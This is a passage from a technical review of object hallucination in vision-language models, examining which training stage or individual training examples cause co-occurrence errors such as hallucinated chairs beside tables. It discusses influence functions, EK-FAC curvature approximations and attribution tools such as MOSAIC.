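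Choosing objects by their frequency in a dataset doesn't fill this gap. Xu and colleagues and *ReactBench* both use frequent pairs, but pairs that are frequent in COCO or Visual Genome tend to be frequent in other photographs and in text too. If edits to common pairs produced larger effects than edits to rare pairs, that would be a better correlation than one based on error counts, because each effect would come from a controlled change to the image. The link between effect size and the training data would still be a correlation.

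## Finding which stage of training supplied the association

A VLM could have learned that tables have chairs from the text used to train its language model, the captions used to train its vision encoder, the captions used to train its connector, or its instruction data. Any of the four could lead to the same wrong answer about a photograph. But they could have changed different weights in the model, because developers usually freeze some parts of a VLM at each stage.

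Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, list the parts that developers trained in several early VLMs. The table shows four of these VLMs.

| Model | Parts trained on alignment captions | Parts trained on instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Connector | Connector |
| MiniGPT-4 | Connector | Connector |
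| LLaVA | Connector | Connector and language model |
| mPLUG-Owl | Encoder and connector | Language model, through small added weights |

A model component that is frozen during a training stage cannot store anything from that stage's data. InstructBLIP's language model was trained only on text, so instruction data could affect the model's answers only through the connector. On POPE, InstructBLIP still made more errors about objects that often appear with those in the image than about other popular objects, so this pattern can arise in a VLM whose language model never trained on image data. In mPLUG-Owl, however, anything learned from the instruction data must be in the language model.

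Newer models are harder to divide up this way, because instruction tuning often updates every part. Shapourian and colleagues mention Penguin-VL, whose vision encoder started out as a small language model, so even an association in its encoder could have come from text.

### Text alone

The simplest way to test whether text is a source is to remove the image. If a VLM gives "chairs" a high probability after "a wooden dining table surrounded by" with no picture, words alone are enough to produce the error. This doesn't show that the model learned the association from the text corpora, because in many VLMs the language model has also trained on image descriptions.

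A better test would compare the VLM with its language model as it was before the visual stages. LLaVA-1.5, for example, started from the text-only model Vicuna. Suppose Vicuna gave "chairs" a probability of 60% after those words and LLaVA-1.5, without an image, gave it 62%. The visual stages would then have added almost nothing to the association in the language model. A rise to 85% would mean they had strengthened it, though possibly by teaching the model how captions are usually phrased.

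Another test uses pairs that are common in photographs but rare in text, such as Bonner and Epstein's example of fruit and kitchen items. If a VLM hallucinates fruit in kitchens as readily as it hallucinates objects that text also links to kitchens, text is unlikely to be the only source of the association.

### The vision encoder's captions

CLIP learns from batches of images and their captions. For image i, it minimises

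−log [exp(sᵢᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / T)],

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the vectors for image i and caption j, and T is a scaling factor. A matching term does the same for each caption. Training therefore moves an image's vector towards its own caption and away from the others. Captions that mention a table often mention chairs as well, so moving pictures of tables slightly towards "chairs" should reduce the loss on average. The encoder's output could then hint at chairs before the language model has done anything.

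The best evidence that word pairings in captions affect CLIP comes from *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025). Qu and Xie counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and kept the 21,718 that occurred more than 10,000 times. They then computed each pair's PMI, a measure of co-occurrence that adjusts for how common each word is.

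They then chose 200,000 pairs in which one word named a class in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, and the other named something else. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, such as one describing a blueberry muffin on a marksman's rifle, and an image generator drew the scene. They tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M picked the correct ImageNet class for each image.

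Its accuracy rose with the pair's PMI (correlation 0.97). Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of images by PMI than for the bottom 5%. The gap was nearly the same for three larger encoders trained on the same captions, at 13.4 points for the largest.

The 0.97 correlation must describe averages over groups of images, because CLIP classifies each image either correctly or incorrectly. If PMI is roughly normally distributed, a 14-point gap implies a correlation of about 0.07 for individual images. PMI therefore predicts average accuracy very well but barely helps predict whether CLIP will misread a particular image.

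As Qu and Xie acknowledge, the image generator could also have contributed. It too learned from captioned images and may draw rare combinations badly. They also pasted small generated objects into real ImageNet photographs and found a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of 10 points. Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs edited this way reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs but made little difference on the fully synthetic images. The encoder's dependence on pairing can therefore change with its training images, at least for one kind of picture.

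To test whether the effect extends to VLMs, they trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on top of the LAION-400M encoder. For each test question, they averaged the PMI of all word pairs in the question and its correct answer. This average correlated with accuracy at 0.70 on TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, and at 0.62 on the open-ended questions in VQAv2, a general question-answering benchmark.

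They repeated the test with the standard LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder OpenAI trained on a private dataset. PMI from LAION-400M predicted its accuracy slightly better, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.73. Qu and Xie suggest that web datasets contain similar pairings, which would make open datasets useful for studying closed models. But counts from captions that an encoder did not train on worked at least as well as counts from captions it did train on, so the correlation cannot show that an association came from LAION-400M in particular. The language model's text probably contains many of the same pairings too.

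More importantly, the study measured accuracy, not hallucination. It shows that CLIP and LLaVA do worse on unusual combinations, whereas the training-data claim predicts more errors when an absent object usually appears with what is visible.

Among VQAv2 questions whose correct answer was yes, LLaVA answered yes more often when the words in the question had a higher PMI, with a correlation of 0.77. Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards yes regardless of the image. But a model that was better at recognising familiar combinations would produce the same result. Questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether there is a chair at a table that has none, would help distinguish the two explanations.

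To isolate the effect of the encoder's training captions, researchers would need to change the encoder and nothing else. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) did something similar with a small Llama 3.2 language model. Using six encoders together instead of CLIP alone raised POPE accuracy from 87.7% to 88.7%. Based on the reported scores, the false-positive rate fell from about 5.7% to 4.5%.

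One of the six encoders, DINOv2, learned from images without captions. A VLM that used only DINOv2 could not have inherited word pairings from its encoder, although DINOv2 may have learned from the images that tables and chairs often appear together. Comparing this VLM with one that used only CLIP, by asking both about absent objects that are usual or unusual for the scene, would test the role of the encoder's training captions more directly than adding encoders does.

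### Alignment captions

If alignment captions supplied the association, a connector never trained on matched images and captions should produce fewer hallucinations. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested PORTAL, which replaces this training with coarse statistical alignment. POPE F1 was 0.2 to 2.2 points higher with PORTAL than with the usual alignment stage across seven combinations of encoder and language model.

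These small gains suggest that matched alignment captions are not the main source of the errors POPE measures, but they don't rule out a smaller contribution. F1 depends partly on how many visible objects the model recognises, and the published comparison doesn't separate absent objects that often appear with the visible ones from other absent objects. Later instruction data could also supply the same pairings.

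### Instruction data and the connector

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Causal-LLaVA* that the association first appears in the connector. They computed LLaVA's average visual representation of each object class at several points in the model, then plotted these averages using principal component analysis, which reduces vectors with thousands of numbers to the few directions in which they vary most. In the plots, they marked the dining table and the ten objects that most often appear with it in COCO.

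The eleven points showed little clustering after the frozen CLIP encoder. They were close together after the connector and stayed close through layer 15 of the language model. They spread out around layer 30, but at the final layer, 40, the dining table was again surrounded by the objects that often appear with it. Hu, Wang and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence in the instruction data draws the representations together and that this causes hallucinations.

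Comparing the encoder and connector plots is useful because both use the same kind of images. If the clustering arose only because pictures of tables also contain chairs, it should already be visible after the encoder. But the comparison can't show that the clustering came from instruction data, because LLaVA's connector trains on alignment captions first. Determining which stage produced it would require a plot made between the two.

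The association may also come from the text the language model was trained on, which may have led it to represent "table", "chair" and "fork" similarly. Because the connector turns visual vectors into a form the language model can use, it might place these objects close together even if it was trained on captions with no unusual pairings. The objects are also similar in meaning, since many of the things that appear with a dining table are things people eat with. Comparing pairs that are equally similar in meaning but differ in co-occurrence would help separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of meaning.

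The paper's attempted fix raises a further doubt. To separate the representations of companion objects, the researchers added modules to the connector and the last layer. In the new plots, the dining table was far from its companions, but the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucination fell only from 52.1% to 51.4%.

The POPE scores are more informative. If the modules removed co-occurrence errors, scores on the co-occurrence split should improve most, but they improved least in all three models.

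| Gain in POPE score (points) | Random | Popular | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA, 13B | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

Either the clustering contributes little to these errors, or the plots don't show the part of the representation that contributes more. Neither possibility fits well with the claim that the clustering is a main cause. The researchers also left the pairings in the instruction data unchanged, so the experiment could not show whether those pairings had produced the clusters.

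### The output layer

Li and colleagues, whose POPEv2 tests covered up objects in training images, argue instead that LLaVA-1.5 represents the image accurately and that the error arises in its output layer. This layer turns the last hidden state into a score for each possible word.

They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal states. They trained the probes to detect dogs, using 7,000 COCO images, half of which contained one. Then they tested the probes on 177 images in which a black rectangle covered the dog. Accuracy was 100% for probes early in the language model and fell to 94.9% in its last layer. LLaVA's own answers were correct for only 80.8% of the images.

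That gap is 25 images, all about dogs. Because every dog was covered, the correct answer was always no, and a probe that always answered no would have scored 100%. The probes were trained on balanced data, so they probably didn't simply answer no every time, but the test doesn't show how well they recognise visible dogs.

The probes also had an easier task than the output layer, because each probe averaged the states at many positions, while the output layer uses only the state at the last position. Information about the missing dog could be present in the image positions but never reach the last one. The failure would then be in how the earlier layers pass information along.

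Li and colleagues also cite the scores for absent objects, such as the higher scores for "TV" and "laptop" when a remote is visible. The output layer computes the score for a word w as

score(w) = u_w · h,

where h is the last hidden state and u_w is a fixed vector for the word. Since u_w is the same for every image, seeing a remote can raise the score for "TV" only by changing h. Perhaps h already represents a television that isn't there. Or perhaps h represents only the remote, and the vector for "TV" responds to it because the two words have similar vectors. Only the second explanation would place the association in the output layer, and the scores alone don't distinguish them.

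Their repair method, Obliviate, changes only this layer, which holds about 2% of the model's weights. The researchers first have LLaVA describe images from its training data again, then extract the phrases that contain hallucinated objects. They train the output layer to make those phrases less likely, and also train it on correct answers so that it keeps its other abilities. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they used 12,000 hallucinated captions and 36,000 other examples.

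Afterwards, the model correctly said no for 84.2% of the covered objects, up from 49.0%. But the published scores imply that it correctly said yes for 82% of the visible objects, down from 95.4%. The share of its captions with a hallucination fell from 46.7% to 34.7%, so the benefit extended beyond yes/no answers. For Qwen2-VL-7B, that share barely changed, from 15.7% to 15.3%.

These results show that changing the output layer can reduce hallucinations in some models, but not that the errors began there, because a change at the last step can compensate for an earlier mistake. Lowering the score for "chair" would suppress hallucinated chairs whether the model had learned the association from text or captions, or had misread a shadow. Obliviate also trains on hallucinated phrases of every kind, without selecting for objects that usually appear with those in the image, and Li and colleagues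 don't report whether errors about such objects fell more than other errors.

### Text the model has already written

Earlier words in a caption can also trigger an association. Once a model has written "dining table", its language model may add chairs even if the visual tokens contain no sign of them. The earlier words only trigger the error, because the model must still have learned in training to continue the sentence that way.

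Datta and Sundararaman looked for this in descriptions of 2,000 COCO images, using COCO for the training counts. For 20% of LLaVA's hallucinated objects and 16% of mPLUG-Owl's, the hallucinated object was the one that appeared most often in training with something the caption had already named. They did not compare these shares with the shares expected by chance, which could be substantial. People appear so often in COCO that "person" is probably the most frequent companion of many objects, and each object already named gives another opportunity for a match.

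A similar problem affects the figures in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*. For LLaVA-1.5, 98% of hallucinated objects co-occurred with a correctly named one, and 67.9% were among the five objects that most often co-occurred with it. The 98% is very weak evidence, since most common objects appear together somewhere in a large dataset. The 67.9% is more specific, but it too needs to be compared with the rate for correctly named objects or for objects chosen at random, weighted by base rates.

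*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* reports that about 95% of hallucinations occurred within three tokens of a token whose probability hardly changed when the researchers added heavy noise to the image. But most tokens in the captions were like this, so correctly named objects must often have been near one too. The noise test also kept the earlier words of the caption. If the model wrote "chair" because it had already written "dining table", "chair" would look independent of the image even though the model may have needed the image to write "dining table".

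The same paper has more direct evidence that training on text continuations matters. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on instruction data, giving more weight to tokens that became likelier when the image was noisy and less to the rest. The resulting model hallucinated in 48.8% of its captions, compared with 57.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The choice of which words to emphasise in training can therefore affect the hallucination rate. The experiment did not vary which objects appeared together.

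An experimenter could isolate the effect of earlier words by keeping the same photograph of a table without chairs and changing the unfinished caption. If "a wooden dining table with" makes the model more likely to mention chairs than "a piece of furniture with" does, the difference comes from the text. When a model answers a yes/no question, it has no earlier words of its own to influence it. Models still give many false positives on POPE, which asks such questions, so the words they have already written can't be the only cause of hallucination.

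### Errors that begin in the image

The strongest opposing explanation is that many hallucinations don't require a learned link between objects. The vision encoder may mistake a shadow or a table leg for a chair, and the language model may then accurately report what the encoder supplied. *Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues this for short answers, where there is little generated text to mislead the model.

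They first compared 500 images for which LLaVA-1.5 answered all ten questions about objects correctly with 500 for which it made at least one mistake. On average, the model's representation of an image was more similar to the correct caption in the first group (0.158) than in the second (−0.122). They also used gradients to map which parts of an image influenced each answer. When the model wrongly reported an absent object, its answer depended on a more concentrated area than when it correctly answered no, as if it had mistaken something specific in the image for the object.

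Next, they changed the visual input or the encoder and measured average accuracy on POPE.

| Change | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Noise added to the image | 73.9% |
| Image reduced to 112 by 112 pixels | 75.1% |
| Weaker CLIP encoder | 82.2% |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP) | 86.4% |

Their most persuasive experiment compares two kinds of training examples. They made small, often hard-to-see changes to images that caused LLaVA to give the wrong answer, then trained the model to separate its representations of the altered and original images. POPE accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. When they replaced the altered images with hallucinated captions written by GPT-5.5, accuracy rose only to 84.9%. If the errors came mainly from misleading text, one might expect the captions to help more.

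This is good evidence that visual quality affects hallucination, but it doesn't exclude co-occurrence, because both explanations predict the same result for noisy images. A model that has learned to associate chairs with tables needs only a vague shape to report a chair, but would need much clearer evidence to report a kite. Adding noise should therefore make it rely more on the learned association. The average accuracy also counts failures to recognise visible objects. It would be more informative to measure false-positive rates before and after adding noise, separately for absent objects that are usual in the scene and those that are unusual.

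The study's results before and after training do allow part of that comparison. Its published POPE scores for LLaVA-1.5 imply these false-positive rates:

| POPE split | Before training | After training on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Popular | 18.1% | 9.3% |
| Co-occurrence | 35.3% | 22.3% |

Before training, the model reported objects that usually accompany those in the image about twice as often as other popular objects. Training removed more than a third of the errors about these companion objects, so many of them could be corrected with visual examples. But the gap between the popular and co-occurrence splits fell only from 17 points to 13. Missing labels and visual resemblance may account for some of the remaining gap. A purely visual explanation would still have to account for why the model so often misreads what it sees as a companion object.

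The training result doesn't show that the fault originated in the encoder either, because Xu, Zhu and colleagues also updated the language model and connector, and gave the language model the highest learning rate. They acknowledge that language priors matter more in long descriptions, where the same training reduced the share of captions with a hallucination only from 50.8% to 49.4%.

*When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) makes a similar argument about attribute errors, such as calling a denim jacket leather. Zhang, Zhan and Wang asked three VLMs yes/no questions about real images, then repeated the questions with a plain grey image, and measured how much each model favoured yes over no. The score with the real image predicted false positives well, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.84, while the grey-image score predicted them poorly, at 0.07 to 0.18.

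The first correlation is high almost by definition, because a false positive occurs exactly when the score with the real image favours yes. That score also includes any prior the model has, so it doesn't measure the visual signal alone. The weak result for the grey image is more meaningful, because it suggests that a general tendency to say "leather" doesn't explain most errors about leather.

For table-and-chair errors, however, a grey image would miss the association because it removes the table that would suggest a chair. The attribute questions partly avoid this problem because they name the jacket. An equivalent test for objects would have to name the table in the question.

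### What a location says about the data

Frozen weights allow the firmest conclusions because later training does not change them. If the clustering of a table with the objects that often appear alongside it were already present in LLaVA's frozen encoder, LLaVA's instruction data could not have caused it. The source of an association that first appears in the connector is less certain, since it may come from the connector's own training data or from a language model that the connector had to adapt to.

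Measuring the same VLM after each stage would narrow the possibilities. Suppose the model reported chairs more often in photographs with tables than in those without, by 5 percentage points after alignment and 20 after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning would have increased the errors, but not necessarily by teaching the pairing. It might have taught the model to write longer descriptions or to answer yes more often, which would expose an association the language model had already learned from text.

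An association can also exist in several parts of a model. If both the encoder and the language model link tables with chairs, correcting only one may leave most of the errors, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the corrected part played no role. Testing the two corrections separately and together would show that both parts contribute.

Locating an error precisely within a model does not show which property of the training data caused it. Zhang and colleagues traced errors about materials to the last layers of one model, where information available in earlier layers became much weaker. They say they cannot determine from their experiments whether this reflects too few training examples about materials or a poor conversion from visual information to words. Similarly, a faulty layer behind hallucinated chairs could result from frequent table-and-chair pairs, a high base rate of chairs,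 or too few examples of tables standing alone. Distinguishing these causes requires evidence about the training examples.

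## Attributing a hallucinated object to individual training examples

Suppose a VLM describes a table with no chairs as "a wooden dining table surrounded by chairs". Training-data attribution would score every training caption by its effect on the word "chairs". A researcher could then check whether the high-scoring captions mention tables and chairs together.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have traced hallucinated objects to individual training examples. The mathematics for doing so exists, and one recent method applies it to VLMs, but tests on language models give several reasons to distrust the attribution scores.

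### How influence functions work

The direct way to measure a caption's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the probability of "chairs" changes. For a dataset of 150,000 examples, that would take 150,000 training runs. Influence functions, an old statistical technique that *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought to deep learning, estimate the change from the trained model alone. The estimate combines three quantities:

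- **The gradient of the hallucinated word's loss, g_q.** The loss is −log P("chairs" | image, prompt, earlier words). Its gradient lists, for every parameter in the model, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased.
- **The gradient of a training example's loss, g_i.** This is the same kind of list for the words of training caption i. Training on the caption pushes the parameters in the direction −g_i.
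- **The curvature matrix, H.** Also called the Hessian, it describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters move. In directions of high curvature, the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. In directions of low curvature, a single example can move them further.

If training has reached a minimum of the average loss, the gradient of that average is zero. Giving example i a small extra weight ε shifts the minimum, changing the parameters by d. To first order, Hd + εg_i = 0, so d = −εH⁻¹g_i. The loss on "chairs" then changes by g_qᵀd, or −ε g_qᵀH⁻¹g_i.

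Papers differ on the sign. Here, the score of example i is

s_i = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_i,

which is positive if the example makes "chairs" more likely. Removing one of N examples corresponds to ε = −1/N, so it should raise the loss on "chairs" by about s_i/N.

### An example with two parameters

A toy model predicts whether a picture's caption mentions chairs, using only whether the picture shows a table. Its prediction is p = a + bt, where t is 1 if there is a table and 0 if not. The parameter a is the prediction for pictures without a table, and b is the amount a table adds to it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the loss is ½(p − y)², where y is 1 if the caption mentions chairs and 0 if not.

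The training set has ten captions. Five describe pictures with tables, and four of those mention chairs. The other five describe pictures without tables, and one of those mentions chairs. The best fit is a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, so the model predicts 0.8 for any picture with a table, including a new one that has no chairs.

To trace this error, we take the loss for the wrong answer, y = 1, which is ½(0.8 − 1)² = 0.02. The gradient of any example's loss is (p − y) × (1, t), so g_q = (−0.2, −0.2). The curvature matrix is the average of (1, t)ᵀ(1, t) over the ten captions. Written row by row, the matrix and its inverse are

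H = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] and H⁻¹ = [2, −2; −2, 4].

Multiplying gives g_qᵀH⁻¹ = (0, −0.4), and each caption's score is this vector times the caption's gradient. The table also shows the score without the curvature matrix and the actual result of removing one caption and refitting the model.

| Caption mentions | Number | g_i | Score without H | Score s_i | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
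|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table and chairs | 4 | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.08 | 0.08 | +0.008 | +0.011 |
| Table only | 1 | (0.8, 0.8) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.032 | −0.020 |
| Chairs only | 1 | (−0.8, 0) | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 4 | (0.2, 0) | −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the curvature matrix, the caption with chairs and no table gets the highest score, although removing it doesn't affect the prediction for tables. Removing it changes the parameter a, which contributes to that prediction, but b changes to compensate when the model is refitted. The curvature matrix accounts for this compensation, so a crude approximation to the matrix could make a hallucination look like an effect of the base rate of chairs when it comes from the pairing of chairs with tables.

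The sign of the score also matters, because the caption with the largest absolute score, the one for a table without chairs, makes the error less likely.

The estimates are reasonable for single captions but poor for groups. Removing all four captions that mention tables and chairs would lower the prediction for tables to 0 and raise the loss by 0.48, but their four estimates add up to only 0.032. High scores for individual captions therefore don't show how large the whole pattern's effect is.

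### Approximating the curvature

A curvature matrix has one row and one column for each parameter. For 600 million parameters, that is 3.6 × 10¹⁷ entries, far too many to store or invert. A widely used approximation is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which works as follows:

1. Treat each layer of the network separately, ignoring curvature between layers.
2. Within a layer, replace the curvature matrix with two much smaller ones. A records how the layer's inputs vary together, and S does the same for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, this replaces about 18 trillion entries with two matrices of about four million each.
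3. Use the eigenvectors of A and S to define a set of directions, and measure the average squared gradient along each. This is the correction that George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, added to the earlier method, K-FAC.
4. To multiply a gradient by H⁻¹, split it into these directions, divide each component by its measured curvature plus a small constant, and recombine them. The constant, called damping, prevents division by numbers close to zero.

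Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to estimate influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found it about as accurate as an older iterative method and much faster, but they covered only one type of layer and searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

Large networks also violate the assumption that training has reached a single minimum. Developers usually stop training earlier, and the loss can curve downwards in some directions. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a version of the curvature matrix with no negative curvature, and add damping. The scores then approximate a different quantity, namely how the current model would shift if one example gained weight while a penalty kept the parameters and the other outputs close to their current values.

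*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) compared this quantity with actual retraining on tasks that included image classification and language modelling. Influence functions matched the quantity well but matched retraining poorly, which is a problem for the training-data claim because that claim is about retraining.

### A procedure for the hallucinated chair

The following steps would apply attribution to the table and chairs:

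1. **Collect the errors.** Find photographs of tables without chairs for which the VLM names chairs, and check them by eye. Use many photographs, so that the result doesn't depend on one caption's wording.
2. **Write a corrected continuation for each.** For example, "surrounded by chairs" becomes "surrounded by bare floor". Score each training example by its effect on the wrong continuation minus its effect on the corrected one, a contrast that Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, introduced for errors in text. Captions that merely encourage the phrase "surrounded by" should then largely cancel out.
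3. **Sort the training examples into four groups:** those that mention a table and a chair, a chair only, a table only, and neither.
4. **Score every example, or a random sample from each group.** Researchers often save time by first keeping only the examples whose gradients resemble g_q. In the toy model, that shortcut would favour the caption with chairs and no table.
5. **Test for over-representation.** Compare each group's share of the top-scoring examples with its share of the data.
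6. **Repeat for correctly named chairs,** using photographs of tables that do have chairs.
7. **Remove the top examples and retrain.** Compare the result with removing equally many random examples, and with removing equally many that mention chairs without tables.

The table shows what steps 5 and 6 might produce for the invented corpus of 100,000 captions. The counts in the last two columns are also invented.

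| Caption mentions | Share of corpus | Among top 1,000 for hallucinated chairs | Among top 1,000 for correctly named chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table and chair | 6% | 360 (6 times expected) | 300 (5 times) |
| Chair only | 6% | 120 (2 times) | 240 (4 times) |
| Table only | 4% | 10 (0.25 times) | 20 (0.5 times) |
| Neither | 84% | 510 (0.6 times) | 440 (0.5 times) |

Any caption containing "chair" may help a model write "chair", so the over-representation of captions with both objects means little without a comparison to captions that mention only chairs. Among the top examples for the hallucinations, captions with both objects are three times as common as captions with chairs only. For the correct mentions, they are only 1.25 times as common. We would expect this pattern if the model infers the hallucinated chairs from the table but recognises the real ones by sight. If the two ratios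 were equal, the scores would show what helps the model write "chairs" in general, but not what leads it to do so wrongly.

Word order could distort this test. Grosse and colleagues found that training text had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. A caption such as "a table with four chairs" might therefore score much higher than "four chairs around a table", although both mention the same pair of objects. In a VLM, the image usually comes before the caption, so the second caption could still teach the model to predict "chairs" from a picture of a table. Scoring the two orders separately would show how much of the association depends on the text.

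Captions with tables and chairs also tend to describe dining rooms, list furniture and come with pictures taken indoors. A further control group could be captions that pair chairs with another indoor object, such as a lamp. If these were just as over-represented, the scores would point to indoor scenes in general.

Step 7 needs random removal as a control because removing examples at random can also change the hallucination rate. In *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, removing a random 10% of LLaVA's instruction data lowered the share of captions with a hallucination from 57.0% to 52.8%. The same drop after removing 10% of the data by influence score would not show that the scores work better than random selection.

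Influence functions can be run on instruction data in a manageable amount of time. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept Influence* that the method took 1,161 seconds for 1,000 training examples in their tests on language models. If the time grows in proportion, 150,000 instruction examples would take about two days, and web caption sets with hundreds of millions of pairs would take years on the same hardware.

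### MOSAIC

The closest existing tool is MOSAIC, which Yao, Yu and colleagues presented in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (October 2026). It links a VLM's output to training examples and to the influential image regions and phrases within them.

MOSAIC adds a sparse autoencoder at one of the VLM's middle-to-late layers. This small network represents the layer's activity as a combination of 8,192 features, at most 128 of which are active at any position in the image or text. Additional training objectives encourage each feature to respond to one compact image region and to the words that describe it. MOSAIC estimates a training example's influence with EK-FAC, then divides that influence among the features according to how much each contributes. Because each feature is active at particular positions, the divided influence can be mapped onto the training image and its caption.

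In the table-and-chair problem, if a caption with both objects had a high score, the map could show whether the influence came through the picture of the table, the word "table" or something else, such as a wooden floor. In one of the paper's examples, the model describes a medicine bottle on a wooden table. Some of the influential training examples involve medicine, but others contain similar packaging or a wooden tabletop.

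Yao and colleagues tested MOSAIC on two VLMs with about two billion parameters each, from the Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model separately for captioning photographs, classifying chest X-rays and answering questions about images. The attribution covers only this fine-tuning data, so it would miss an association that a model had already learned from text or earlier captions.

To check that the features matter, Yao and colleagues removed the 256 features with the most influence. This changed 38.3% of Gemma's answers about images, compared with 8.3% when they removed the 256 most active features. This is good evidence that the model relies on the selected features, but not that the selected training examples taught it to. Testing that would require retraining the model without those examples. They did not do this, and they list stronger validation against retraining as future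 work.

In another experiment, they removed the image and recalculated the influences for the same outputs. Across the six combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between influence with and without the image ranged from −0.80 to −0.56 for training examples and from 0.54 to 0.80 for features. They conclude that visual evidence changes which training examples support an output much more than which concepts are influential.

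The negative correlations may largely reflect how the study selected examples, rather than a reversal of the ranking when the image was removed. For each condition, MOSAIC first retrieved a separate pool of candidates with similar gradients. Only 2% to 15% of the examples in the two pools combined appeared in both, and the correlation covers examples from either pool. If an example missing from a pool counts as having no influence there, two pools with no examples in common would give a correlation of about −0.86, whatever the scores within each pool. Among the examples in both pools, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.85.

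The image clearly affected which examples MOSAIC retrieved. A similar experiment on hallucinations could keep the words "a wooden dining table surrounded by" and score the same training examples with and without the photograph. If captions with tables and chairs were equally over-represented both times, their influence on the error would not depend on the photograph.

Yao and colleagues name hallucination analysis as a direction for future work. The closest case they examine is a single wrong answer about an image, where the influential training examples match the visible content that misled the model. They don't test whether object co-occurrence explains such errors.

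Two studies have scored VLM training examples to reduce hallucination, but neither traces a particular hallucinated object to individual examples. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* scores examples by how much their words depend on the image. *Less is More* (2024) scores them by their effect on the model's ability to end a description. Removing the worst-scoring 20% cut hallucinations by about 23%.

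### Faulty examples and true ones

Ladhak and colleagues provide the closest precedent for tracing hallucinations, although their models handled only text. They first created a test with a known answer by replacing some names in the training news summaries with unrelated ones, such as "England" with "China" in 2,383 summaries, about 1.2% of the data. After training, they checked whether attribution methods could find the altered summaries.

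A common gradient-based method did worse than BM25, a standard search formula that compares only the words of two texts. Ladhak and colleagues' method did much better, with a mean average precision of 0.93, where 1 means that every altered summary ranks above every unaltered one. Starting from the trained model, it takes a few training steps towards the wrong outputs and, separately, a few towards the corrected ones, which avoids the curvature matrix. Each training example's score is its loss under the model trained towards the corrected outputs minus its loss under the model trained towards the wrong ones. A high score means that the example is harder to fit once the error is corrected, so it probably helped to cause the error.

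They then applied the method to real errors in summaries of *New York Times* articles, where a model had named people the article did not mention. Removing the high-scoring examples and retraining reduced these errors by 70%, compared with 20% for the best alternative method.

This result may not apply to hallucinated chairs. The high-scoring summaries often contained the same error as the model's output, naming people missing from their articles. But the captions from which a VLM learns to pair tables with chairs can be entirely accurate, because many pictures show both. In that case the hallucination wouldn't come from any individual faulty caption, and removing accurate captions would also remove evidence the model needs to recognise real chairs.

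Kowal and colleagues also got a positive result with data in which the bad examples were clearly different from the rest. They fine-tuned two language models on mixtures in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. This made the models behave badly on unrelated questions too. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the bad behaviour.

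Their main proposal is to calculate influence on a concept instead of on one particular output. The concept is a direction in the model's internal activations that a simple classifier can find. For hallucinated chairs, this direction could separate images in which the model detects chairs from images in which it does not. Attribution might then select fewer captions that merely share words with the output.

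### Scores can reflect a feature that accompanies the right one

The danger most relevant to co-occurrence is that an example may score highly because of something that merely accompanies the property of interest. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested for this in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text, and a second set on the same text without the sentences that contained a chosen property. They studied only the cases that a model got right when trained with those sentences and wrong when trained without them. They tested whether three attribution methods could find the relevant sentences. Each method's score was based on the contrast between a correct and an incorrect sentence.

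Results for grammar varied by construction. The best method's top ten contained the target construction up to 86% of the time for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was only 30%, while BM25 found them perfectly.

Their test of facts is closer to the table-and-chair problem because it also concerns pairs, such as Paris and France in the fact that Paris is the capital of France. With K-FAC and a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten influential sentences mentioned both members of the pair. Another 66% mentioned just one, although one would expect influential sentences to mention both.

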